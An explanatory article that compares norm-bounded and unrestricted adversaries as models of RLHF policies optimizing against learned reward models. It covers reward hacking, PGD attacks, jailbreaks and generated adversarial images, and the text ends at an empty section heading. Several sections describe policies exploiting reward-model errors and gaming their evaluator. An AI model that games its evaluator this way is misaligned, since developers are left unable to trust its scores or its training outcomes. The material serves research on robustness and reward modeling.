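# Norm-bounded and unrestricted adversaries as models of optimization against a learned objective

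## Learned objectives, and what it means to call a policy an adversary

A learned objective is a scoring function that developers fit to data because they can't write down what they want as a formula. The main example in current AI is the reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating the response. Developers fit it to human preferences and then train a language model to produce responses that score well. A well-known weakness of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is that the score can go up without the responses getting better.

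Researchers often describe this weakness in terms from adversarial robustness, a field that studies people who craft inputs to make a model fail. Much of that work deals with a norm-bounded adversary, who may change a given input only slightly, as measured by a mathematical norm. An unrestricted adversary may submit any input for which people can tell what the right answer would be. A language model in training may write anything, since it has no given text to stay close to. Which defences from robustness research can carry over to reward models depends partly on how well either adversary describes such training.

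### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Preference data come from people who see a prompt and two responses and pick the better response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label records only which response won, not why, and here the winning response was correct, longer and more cautious, so any of these could explain the choice.

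The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response (y⁺) to another (y⁻) depends only on the difference:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. To train the reward model, developers look for the network weights that make the recorded choices most probable. That amounts to minimizing the average, over all pairs, of the Bradley-Terry loss:

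loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

A pair that the network ranks correctly by 2 points adds about 0.13 to the total loss, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by 2 points adds about 2.13. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every score would fit the data equally well.

The language model then becomes the policy, which is to say a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt. Training starts from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it stands after imitating human-written answers, and looks for the π that maximizes

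E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The expectation runs over prompts and the responses that the policy generates. KL divergence is the average, over those responses, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). A policy that always gave one response, to which the reference policy assigned a probability of 1 in 100, would have a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The coefficient β sets how much reward each nat of divergence must add. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for maximizing this objective, samples responses, scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers include the KL term because a policy that drifts far from its starting point may raise its score by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

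### When score and quality come apart

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies that refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" after training that put heavy weight on a reward model for harmlessness. That reward model gave the refusals high scores, but another reward model that was not used in training gave them low scores.

The proxy reward is the number that the training reward model returns. True utility is the response quality that this number stands in for, which here means how well the response serves a person asking about yogurt. Nobody observes true utility directly, and the held-out reward model only approximates it, with errors of its own. Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, is a rise in proxy reward that comes from the reward model's errors. These errors can be quite local, as the problem did not arise on a dataset of actually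 harmful prompts, where refusal was the right response.

Overoptimization is a stage of training in which proxy reward rises while true utility falls. Suppose that a policy starts out willing to help with dangerous requests. As it learns to decline them, its harmlessness score and true utility both rise. Once few dangerous requests are left to decline, it can raise its score further by declining harmless ones, which lowers true utility. The yogurt result compares policies trained with different weightings, so it does not trace this course over time. The term comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), whose experiments used a gold reward model, a network that takes the place of the human annotators and later scores the results. In those experiments, a KL penalty brought no measurable gain in gold score at a given divergence. Exploitation does not always show up as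 overoptimization. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that an exploit can be present from the start, or can raise the proxy while quality stays the same.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Proxies that leave out some terms or ignore fine distinctions usually fail this test, contrary to what they had hoped. When every stochastic policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, trivial cases aside. Whether a proxy is safe to optimize therefore depends a good deal on which policies training can reach.

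### Adversarial examples and threat models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an adversary designs to force a machine learning system into erroneous outputs, such as a spam email worded to get past a filter. Testing the claim that a filter resists such inputs requires a threat model, which specifies the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. To compare adversaries with policies, it helps to divide capabilities into a feasible set and a budget, and to add a judge.

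An adversary may aim to cause any error or one particular error. Makers of malware, for example, want a detector to pass a malicious program, and gain nothing when it flags a harmless one. The adversary's access to the model ranges from full access to its weights (white-box) to a limited number of queries (black-box).

The feasible set contains the inputs that the adversary may submit. Defenders have to exclude something, since an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the network's weights or repaint a picture until it showed a different object. They usually take a natural input x and allow only inputs x′ within a small distance ε of it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, for instance, no pixel may change by more than ε, and the attacker searches within that limit using a method such as projected gradient descent. The budget limits how many queries or steps, or how much computing time, the attacker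 can use in the search. Robustness papers also call ε a "perturbation budget", but ε defines the feasible set and doesn't limit how long the attacker can search it.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. For small changes to images, the threat model assumes that x′ keeps the label of x, so nobody has to relabel it, but a newly written response has no earlier label to keep. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attack as successful when it produces two responses that the target reward model and a gold standard rank in opposite orders. The gold standard is a stronger reward model in the synthetic experiments, and human or language-model judges elsewhere. Because two similar responses can meet this test by chance, the synthetic experiments also require the response to score above the reference policy's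 average on the target model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below that policy's average on the gold model.

### Selection without intent

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a machine learning system as having an "adversarial relationship with its reward function". In one example, a designer notices that a cleaning robot gets more cleaning done on days when it uses more bleach, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. The paper describes a system that would like to exploit its reward, which suggests a plan, but this behavior can arise without one.

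A response's proxy reward is its true utility plus an error. Selecting for high proxy reward therefore favors responses with large positive errors as well as those with high utility. This happens even in best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing any weights. Wahi states that the optimizer need not represent the evaluator's defect, because retaining high scores is enough to concentrate probability on it.

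Statisticians know the effect as the optimizer's curse or winner's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) puts a size on it. Take a change that makes a system worse by an amount e, and a measurement whose noise averages zero with a standard deviation of e. The measurement is unbiased. If a developer accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, the average error among accepted changes is about 1.53e, so a harmful change looks like a gain of roughly half e. For the best-measured of K candidates, on fresh data, the expected overstatement is

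(1 − h²) · σ · κ(K)

where h² is the share of the variation in measured effects that is real, σ is the spread of those measurements, and κ(K) is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws: about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 2.5 for 100. A wider search makes the winner's score less trustworthy.

Fresh noise is less harmful than errors that repeat. A reward model with fixed weights makes the same errors again and again, so a policy can exploit a single error thousands of times. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to score apologies highly. The policy kept producing apologies until the training run collapsed.

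*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the mechanism with three possible outputs. The starting policy produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true acceptability with a spurious score that puts the rare, poor output on top. On ordinary samples the proxy looks informative, because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and the rare one hardly appears. But the best policy under the KL-penalized objective multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the proxy reward. If the rare output's reward is 0.1 higher than the best output's, its odds against the best output rise from about 1 to 25 under the starting policy to 1 to 9 with β at 0.1, and to 6 to 1 with β at 0.02.

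If a reward model overrates every response by the same constant, the error does no harm, because the ranking is unchanged and selection works as it should. Wahi uses this case to show that the effect of an error depends on how it relates to the outputs that optimization favours. He also observes that maximizing the proxy differs from maximizing the gap between proxy and truth. An attacker tries to maximize the gap, while training rewards any increase in the proxy score, including increases that come from real improvement.

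The policy is therefore an adversary only in the limited sense that a search selects its outputs using the score whose errors are in question. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can also lead a model to treat the evaluator as an object separate from the task, and to game it as a general strategy. Such a policy would look much more like an attacker with a goal. But best-of-n sampling shows that selection produces exploitation even without such a strategy.

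### What average accuracy leaves out

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with people on pairs held out from training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 81.2% agreement with human judgment on such a set for its strongest model. That figure is an average over responses collected beforehand, but the optimized policy's responses come from a different distribution. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimization pushes the policy toward kinds of responses that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score.

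Random testing is also bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases, which a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. That figure does not apply to an optimizer that gains from the failure, because the optimizer does not sample at random.

More careful statistics will not necessarily close the gap between promised and realized outcomes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the predictive model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the data come from randomized treatment, and fitting and evaluation use separate samples. The optimized choice still falls where data are sparse, and the promised outcome can be large when the realized one is zero. The case is stylized, but *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds a similar problem with reward models. It compares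 proxies that reverse the ranking of the best few percent of responses with proxies that reverse the ranking of the worst few percent. The two kinds of proxy would be hard to distinguish by an average over all responses. When the errors are among the best responses, however, the policy can look acceptable after a small move from the reference policy, but its win rate collapses as the move grows.

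Held-out accuracy can predict how well a reward model performs under light optimization. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark where the task is mostly to pick the one correct response out of four. They then used each model to pick the best of 16 samples on downstream tasks, and the two results correlated at 0.87. Choosing among 16 samples is a light search whose results stay close to what the reference policy writes anyway. When they trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models, the benchmark mainly separated poor reward models from decent ones, and scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar policies. Reward models built on a different base model from the policy's often failed to help even when they had top scores. These runs do not isolate exploitation, because Malik and colleagues report only the best checkpoint of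 each run, which leaves out any later decline. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

A developer needs to know how accurate the reward model is on the outputs that the search will select, and that depends on the search. In principle, a language model gives some probability to every finite text, which would make the feasible set unrestricted. But best-of-16 will almost never find a response that the reference policy would write once in a billion draws, while PPO might gradually make it common. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) made the related point that an agent cannot simply synthesize any input to its reward model, as most attackers in the robustness literature can, and has to bring that input about through its own behaviour. One could measure the budget in samples, training steps or, as in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward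 optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), nats of divergence from the reference policy. The question is then which feasible set, budget and search procedure describe the selection that training performs.

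## The norm-bounded adversary and what its bound guarantees

The norm-bounded adversary starts from an input x with a known correct label y. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss of a model with weights θ, which is high when the model answers wrongly. The adversary's problem is then to

maximize L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, nested this problem inside training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the data as they come. Their version looks for weights that keep the loss small after the adversary has done the worst possible thing to every example:

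min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Solving the inner problem means attacking the network, and solving the outer one is adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs that an adversary has found against it. If the whole expression is close to zero, hardly any input from the data has an adversarial example within ε, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. This is a much stronger guarantee than resistance to a list of known attacks. But Carlini and colleagues point out that the inner maximum is usually intractable to compute exactly. Researchers therefore approximate it with a search, and they measure resistance only to that search.

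### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), a slightly confusing name, since the attacker climbs the loss. The search begins at a random point in the ball of radius ε around x. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, holding the weights fixed, and so learns for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Every pixel then moves by a fixed step α in the harmful direction. If the result lies outside the ball, the attacker projects it back to the nearest point inside, and repeats the procedure from there:

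x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here Π is the projection, which under the ℓ∞ norm clips each pixel to within ε of its starting value. With ε = 0.3, a pixel that started at 0.50 must stay between 0.20 and 0.80, so the projection reduces a value of 0.805 to 0.80.

For MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and took 40 steps of 0.01. Those steps total 0.4, enough to reach the edge of the ball from the original image. For the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, with pixel values up to 255, they set ε to 8 and took seven steps of 2.

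Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε and needs less computation than PGD. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, this attack cut the accuracy of an undefended MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. It is less useful for training, because networks trained against it at large ε overfitted to the narrow set of examples it produces and had no robustness to PGD. When trained against PGD instead, the MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy and the CIFAR-10 network 45.8% against the strongest attacks in the study.

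The evidence that PGD gets close to the true maximum is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will do much better, but acknowledge that such attacks could miss isolated points with much higher loss.

### What each norm allows

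An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.3. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance. A radius of 2 lets the attacker turn four pixels from black to white, or change every pixel by about 0.07. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and a radius of 10 lets the attacker turn ten pixels from black to white, or change every pixel by about 0.013. Researchers also use ℓ0, which counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes, although it isn't strictly a norm.

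The choice of norm determines whether the attacker makes many faint changes or a few drastic ones. A change that is small under one norm can be large under another. For example, the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3 can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of 8.4.

### Labels without a human judge

The ball is useful mainly because of the label-preservation assumption, that x′ has the same correct label as x. A computer can then check an attack by comparing the model's answer on x′ with the label of x. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a kind of active learning, in which a model requests labels for new points, but here a rule that copies labels from nearby points replaces the human labeler. This avoids a lot of human labeling, since adversarial training on MNIST makes a new version of each of the 60,000 training images on every pass through the data.

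For a reward model, the corresponding assumption is that a slightly altered response is about as good as the original. If so, any large change in the score is an error, and an evaluator can detect it without reading the altered response.

The ball also makes defenses comparable, since two research groups can test their models on the same data at the same ε. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that an attack gives a lower bound on the worst change in the model's output, because the attacker has produced that change. A certificate, which is a proof covering every point in the ball, gives an upper bound. Most certification methods either do not scale to large datasets or add a lot of computation, and a wide gap often remains between the change the best attack produces and the certified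 upper bound.

### When distance and meaning disagree

Small changes to an input can change its correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A model that resists all changes of that size will still label the image "3", which is now wrong. They call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. In the more familiar, sensitivity-based kind, the model's label changes even though the image's meaning hasn't.

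Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a certified model. Its developers had proved that, for 87% of MNIST test images, it would return the test label under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 images within that distance by an automated method and 50 more by hand, then asked people to label them. On the automated set, the model returned the original test label 96% of the time, about as expected from the proof, but it agreed with the people's labels on only 63% of the images. On the handmade set, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is correct, but it covers changes large enough that people often see a different digit.

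Choosing a smaller radius does not solve the problem. Even models trained against ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 did worse on these images than an undefended model. The radius would also have to be larger to include some harmless changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that shifting an image by one pixel is hardly visible but, for most images, is a large change under any ℓp norm. They also altered the background of MNIST images while keeping the digits readable, and the network by Mądry and colleagues classified none of them correctly. A ball big enough to contain those images would also contain images of other digits. Under the ℓ∞ norm, any radius above 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform gray.

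A better distance would always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding its nearest labeled neighbor. Much the same should apply to responses, since a distance that tracked response quality well enough to define a safe ball would already measure most of what the reward model is meant to measure.

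### A linear reward with 1,000 features

Suppose that a reward model computes r(x) = w·x from 1,000 numerical features of a response, and that every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 raises each feature that has a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers each of the others by 0.1. The score goes up by

0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1

and no other change within the radius does better. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule: the score can rise by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of features. They use it to explain why adversarial examples exist at all. No feature moves far, but the combined effect grows in proportion to the number of features.

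Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each feature moves up or down by 0.1, the score typically moves by about 0.03. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.03 barely shifts the odds between two equal responses, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning. Noise is therefore also a poor substitute for an adversary in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise to the training images, their network misclassified 86% to 90% of the fast-gradient-sign examples. After adversarial training, a larger network of the same kind misclassified 17.9%.

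High dimension can make a model's verdict surprisingly fragile. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for flipping a linear classifier, which answers according to the sign of w·x. Moving every feature by

2·|w·x| / ‖w‖₁

in the unfavorable direction turns a score of s into −s. In the example, ‖w‖₁, the sum of the sizes of all the weights, is 10. If the features are +1 or −1 at random, a typical score is around 0.3, so a change of about 0.06 in each feature reverses it.

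Now let every feature take any value from −5 to 5. Starting from the origin, where the score is 0, a search can raise it by up to

5 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 50

The weights are the same as before, and the model would still pass a test that allowed a rise of 1 at radius 0.1. A score of 50 does no harm if the response really is that good. But suppose 100 of the features have nothing to do with quality, so their weights should be zero. Inside the small ball, those features can add at most 0.1 to the score, an error that would hardly show up in a robustness test. In the larger region they can add up to 5, which is enough to decide almost any comparison.

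Real reward models are not linear, but a similar limit applies to any function that is nowhere too steep. A function r is Lipschitz with constant K if, for every pair of inputs,

|r(x′) − r(x)| ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖

For the linear reward and the ℓ∞ norm, K is ‖w‖₁, which is 10. The bound is 1 at a distance of 0.1 and 50 at a distance of 5, the same as the numbers above. K depends on the norm and is about 0.32 for ℓ2 distance and 0.01 for ℓ1 distance.

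If people have rated a response and the reward model scores it correctly, the bound keeps the scores of very similar responses close to that correct score. At a distance of 5, the bound allows anything from 50 points below to 50 points above, which is no practical restriction. Even this assumes that K holds everywhere. Adversarial training is only meant to keep the model steady within ε of the training inputs, and it doesn't limit how steep the model can be further out. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after the changes exceeded that size.

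### What replaces the ball for text

A text is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a token can't be increased by 0.1. Researchers who want a bounded adversary for language therefore need another way to define which texts are nearby.

For text, the bound can be a number of edits, so that the attacker may insert, delete or replace at most k tokens. This limit is easy to enforce, but the set of allowed texts grows quickly with k. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 100-token response has about 5 million neighbors at one replacement and about 12 trillion at two. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" from "do not mix bleach and ammonia" takes one edit and makes the advice dangerous, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word.

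A narrower rule allows only synonym swaps, from an approved list for each word. A text with ten replaceable words and five options for each has nearly 10 million versions, most of which should mean roughly what the original did. The label-preservation assumption is more plausible under this rule, but it depends on the list, and words are synonyms only in some contexts. For example, "luminous" can replace "bright" when it describes a lamp, but not when it describes a student.

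The third substitute restores the geometry by working on embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens. An attacker can add a small vector to each embedding while staying inside a ball. Gradients work again and PGD applies almost unchanged, which makes the method convenient for adversarial training, including the training of reward models. However, the altered vectors usually correspond to no token, so nobody can type the input and a human judge cannot read it. Schwinn and colleagues note that attacks on a model's internal representations require access to its weights, and regard them mostly as a development tool.

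### The dispute of 2018 and 2019

Gilmer and colleagues objected to the norm ball on security grounds. Well over fifty defense papers gave the attacker a random starting image and allowed only a small change to it, measured in an ℓp norm. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to keep their changes imperceptible, and could not find a compelling one. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright detector can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

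Gilmer and colleagues add that an attacker may only need to submit unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on those inputs. The CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of unmodified images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Gilmer and colleagues also treat adversarial robustness as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a metric stops being useful once people optimize for it. This links the subject closely to reward exploitation, though they were concerned with attackers.

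Carlini and colleagues concede much of this. They call the ℓp threat model highly limited and agree that robustness inside the ball does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. But they argue that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under realistic threats too. They also value the threat model's precision, which makes it possible to prove a defense wrong. Ian Goodfellow co-authored both papers, and in a footnote to the earlier one he defends research on small perturbations as basic research that may later help with security. He and his co-authors had meant the ℓp problem as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions essentially trained on the metric itself, and they did not seem to generalize.

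The two sides disagree mainly about whether the toy problem deserves more work, and less about the facts. The inference that Carlini and colleagues defend is sound when the ball preserves labels and a realistic attacker can submit everything in it, because the attacker's worst case is then at least as bad as the worst case in the ball. This is mostly reasonable for images. For text, the inference works when the bound limits the number of edits, but not when it is a ball in embedding space, which contains inputs that no attacker can send.

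A two-word edit that fools a reward model proves that an error exists, but not that a policy optimized against the model with best-of-n sampling or PPO would ever find it. Developers would most like to infer safety outside the norm ball from good behavior inside it, but neither paper supports that inference.

### What the years of work achieved

Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in a 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, that robustness to ℓp-bounded changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of research. Nicholas Carlini counts more than 9,000 papers in this area in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He says that when researchers plotted the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2020, it seemed on course for about 90%, but it leveled off over the next four years.

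Carlini also shows that the evaluations were hard to get right. A defense from a leading security conference appeared to reach nearly 100% accuracy under its developers' own attack, higher than its 92% without any attack. He changed one character in the code, so that the attack followed the gradient in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. Because the threat model was precise, everyone could agree that the defense had failed. Carlini says he could test a new image defense within two days, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to do the same for a language model.

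Research on language models nevertheless dropped the bound, and Rando and colleagues explain why. For an image classifier, the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, so researchers used the ball as a rough way to require that the cat stay a cat. A jailbreak, a text that gets a language model past its safeguards, breaks a rule that applies to every input. If a model should never explain how to build a bomb, it doesn't matter which prompt produced the explanation or how far that prompt is from another.

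Dropping the bound had drawbacks. Gradient methods work badly on discrete text, and when both papers appeared, people still found more damaging inputs than automated attacks did. Deciding whether an attack succeeded now takes a judge, usually another language model, which can be mistaken or vulnerable to the same attack. Schwinn and colleagues also describe the loss of a useful check. With images, an attack that has no limit on distance should always succeed, so a failure means something is wrong with the evaluation. Automated attacks on language models often fall well short of a 100% success rate even when the model has no defense, so a low rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

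Both papers recommend returning to narrower problems where success can be measured. Rando and colleagues also report the opposing view, that the field is finally working on real security problems. Researchers could have defined a bounded version of jailbreaking, for instance by limiting the attacker to a fixed-length prefix, but they have mostly chosen not to.

Reward models fit neither case well. The right answer depends on the input, as it does for an image classifier. But the policy's outputs are as unrestricted as a jailbreaker's prompts, and the developer has no rule, such as "never explain how to build a bomb", that determines the right answer for every input in advance.

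## Unrestricted and semantic adversarial examples

In 2018, several researchers dropped the norm ball for image classifiers too. They let the attacker submit any picture and asked people what it showed, so the right answer still depended on the input but no longer had to come from a nearby labeled image. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, turned this into a definition. Let f be the classifier, and let o be an oracle that returns the label people would give. The oracle covers only the set O of images that look legitimate to people. An unrestricted adversarial example is then any image x for which

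x ∈ O and f(x) ≠ o(x)

Norm-bounded adversarial examples are the special case in which x also lies within ε of a correctly classified test image with the same label.

### Rotated birds, invented digits and static

Unrestricted adversarial examples include inputs that have little in common. Rotating a photograph of a bird by 30 degrees changes nearly every pixel, but the photograph still shows a bird. If the rotated photograph fools the classifier, it is a semantic adversarial example, meaning one made by changing a meaningful property such as pose, color or wording. A digit that a generative model draws from scratch has no original, but people may all read it as a 7. Random static also has no original and shows nothing, but a classifier may label it a lion with near certainty.

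Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced nonsense images by simulated evolution. They started from random pixels, mutated them, and kept an image whenever the network assigned it to some class with more confidence than it had any earlier image. Within 50 generations, a network trained on MNIST was 99.99% confident that unreadable images were particular digits. A network trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with pixel noise. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the classes was about 22%, although 45 classes reached 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved small programs that draw regular patterns, and the median rose to 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for natural photographs.

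Many of these patterns contained only part of an object from the class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background but no ball. Features that distinguished baseballs from the other 999 classes were enough for a high score, so the search did not have to produce a whole ball. Some patterns repeated a part many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier divides the entire space of images among its classes, and so assigns to "baseball" a much larger region than photographs of baseballs occupy. An image deep inside that region can get a high score without resembling any of those photographs.

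They also tried retraining the networks with the nonsense images as an extra class. On MNIST, evolution still found new images that fooled the network after 15 rounds. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence in evolved images from 88% to 12%, perhaps because the evolved patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits.

None of these images is an unrestricted adversarial example as Song and colleagues define the term. The images are nonsense, so they lie outside O and have no correct label that the classifier's output could differ from.

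### Rotations and translations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. An attack therefore consists of three numbers, the angle and two shifts, whereas an attacker with an ℓ∞ ball around an MNIST image controls 784 pixel values. The set of images the spatial attacker can produce is tiny by comparison, but most of it lies far outside any ball of the usual size.

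Engstrom and colleagues searched this set in three ways. They ran 200 steps of PGD on the three numbers, they tried ten random settings and kept the one with the highest loss, and they tried every setting on a grid of 775. The accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell as follows:

| Dataset | No attack | PGD | Worst of ten random tries | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 80% | 73% | 26% |
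| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 63% | 20% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 63% | 48% | 31% |

Trying ten random combinations of angle and shifts reduced the classifier's accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did on every dataset. The loss has many low local maxima as the angle and shifts vary, and gradient search gets stuck on them. Mądry and colleagues had not seen this problem inside the norm ball, so a search method that works well for one adversary can badly underestimate another. The random search is best-of-n sampling with the classifier's loss in place of the proxy reward, and it needs no access to the weights.

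Adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes raised accuracy against the grid only from 3% to 6% on CIFAR-10, and lowered it from 26% to 1% on MNIST. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test on images with a black border, which kept the whole picture in view. Accuracy still fell to 7% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, so cropped corners don't explain the errors.

Training on random rotations and shifts raised accuracy against the grid to 59% on CIFAR-10 but only to 33% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random tries raised these figures to 69% and 53%. When the classifier also took a vote over several randomly transformed copies of each input, its best results were 82% and 56%. Networks built since 2017 still have this problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that shifting an image by one pixel significantly changed the representation that state-of-the-art models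 computed for about 40% of test images. Their remedy, a rule for choosing how to crop the image, cut the success rate of one-pixel attacks to under 5% and lowered accuracy by 1%.

These attacks needed no human judges, since a moderate rotation or shift almost never changes what a labeled image shows.

### Searching a generative model

Song and colleagues had no old label to copy. They used a generator g(z, y), a network that turns a random vector z and a requested label y into an image, and they searched over z instead of over pixels. Suppose that the attacker wants a picture that people read as a 3 and the classifier reads as a 5. The attacker requests a 3 and looks for the z that minimizes

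−log f(5 | g(z, 3)) + λ₁ · D(z, z⁰) − λ₂ · log c(3 | g(z, 3))

The first term falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The middle term penalizes any coordinate of z that moves more than a small distance from a random starting point z⁰. The last term rewards images that a second classifier c, trained together with the generator, still classifies as a 3.

This attack also uses a ball, though a soft one, around a random point in the generator's latent space. Song and colleagues include it because the search might otherwise arrive at the same image every time. Many small changes in z can add up to a large change in the classifier's score, as small changes to pixels do.

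This procedure doesn't guarantee that a person will see a 3, so Song and colleagues showed every image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. Each worker could choose a label or reject the image, and the majority vote decided the result. On ordinary MNIST images, the majority vote matched the known label 99.6% of the time.

They first attacked two MNIST classifiers certified against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. For each digit they generated 1,000 images that the classifier got wrong, and the workers confirmed the intended digit for 87% of the images made against one classifier and 89% of those made against the other. Against adversarially trained classifiers, the rates were 85% on MNIST, 84% on photographs of house numbers and 91% on faces that the classifier sorted by gender. Norm-bounded attacks on the same three classifiers had succeeded 10%, 60% and 21% of the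 time.

These two sets of figures are hard to compare. A norm-bounded attack's rate is the share of test images on which it fools the classifier, whereas Song and colleagues' rate is the share of their generated images that people accept. Against the certified classifiers, they counted only images that had already fooled the target, so their rate does not measure how often a search fails. The experiment still shows that an attacker can produce many readable, misclassified digits against a classifier whose certificate is valid. Song and colleagues point out that this does not break the certificates, which cover only the neighborhoods of known images.

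The generated digits were readable but did not look natural. Workers shown one next to a real image picked out the generated one about 77% of the time (chance is 50%). They picked out PGD images 93% of the time when the perturbation radius was large enough to fool the same classifier equally often. Most of the errors on the generated images were specific to the network under attack. An undefended network with the same architecture classified 95% of the generated images correctly.

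### The bird-or-bicycle contest

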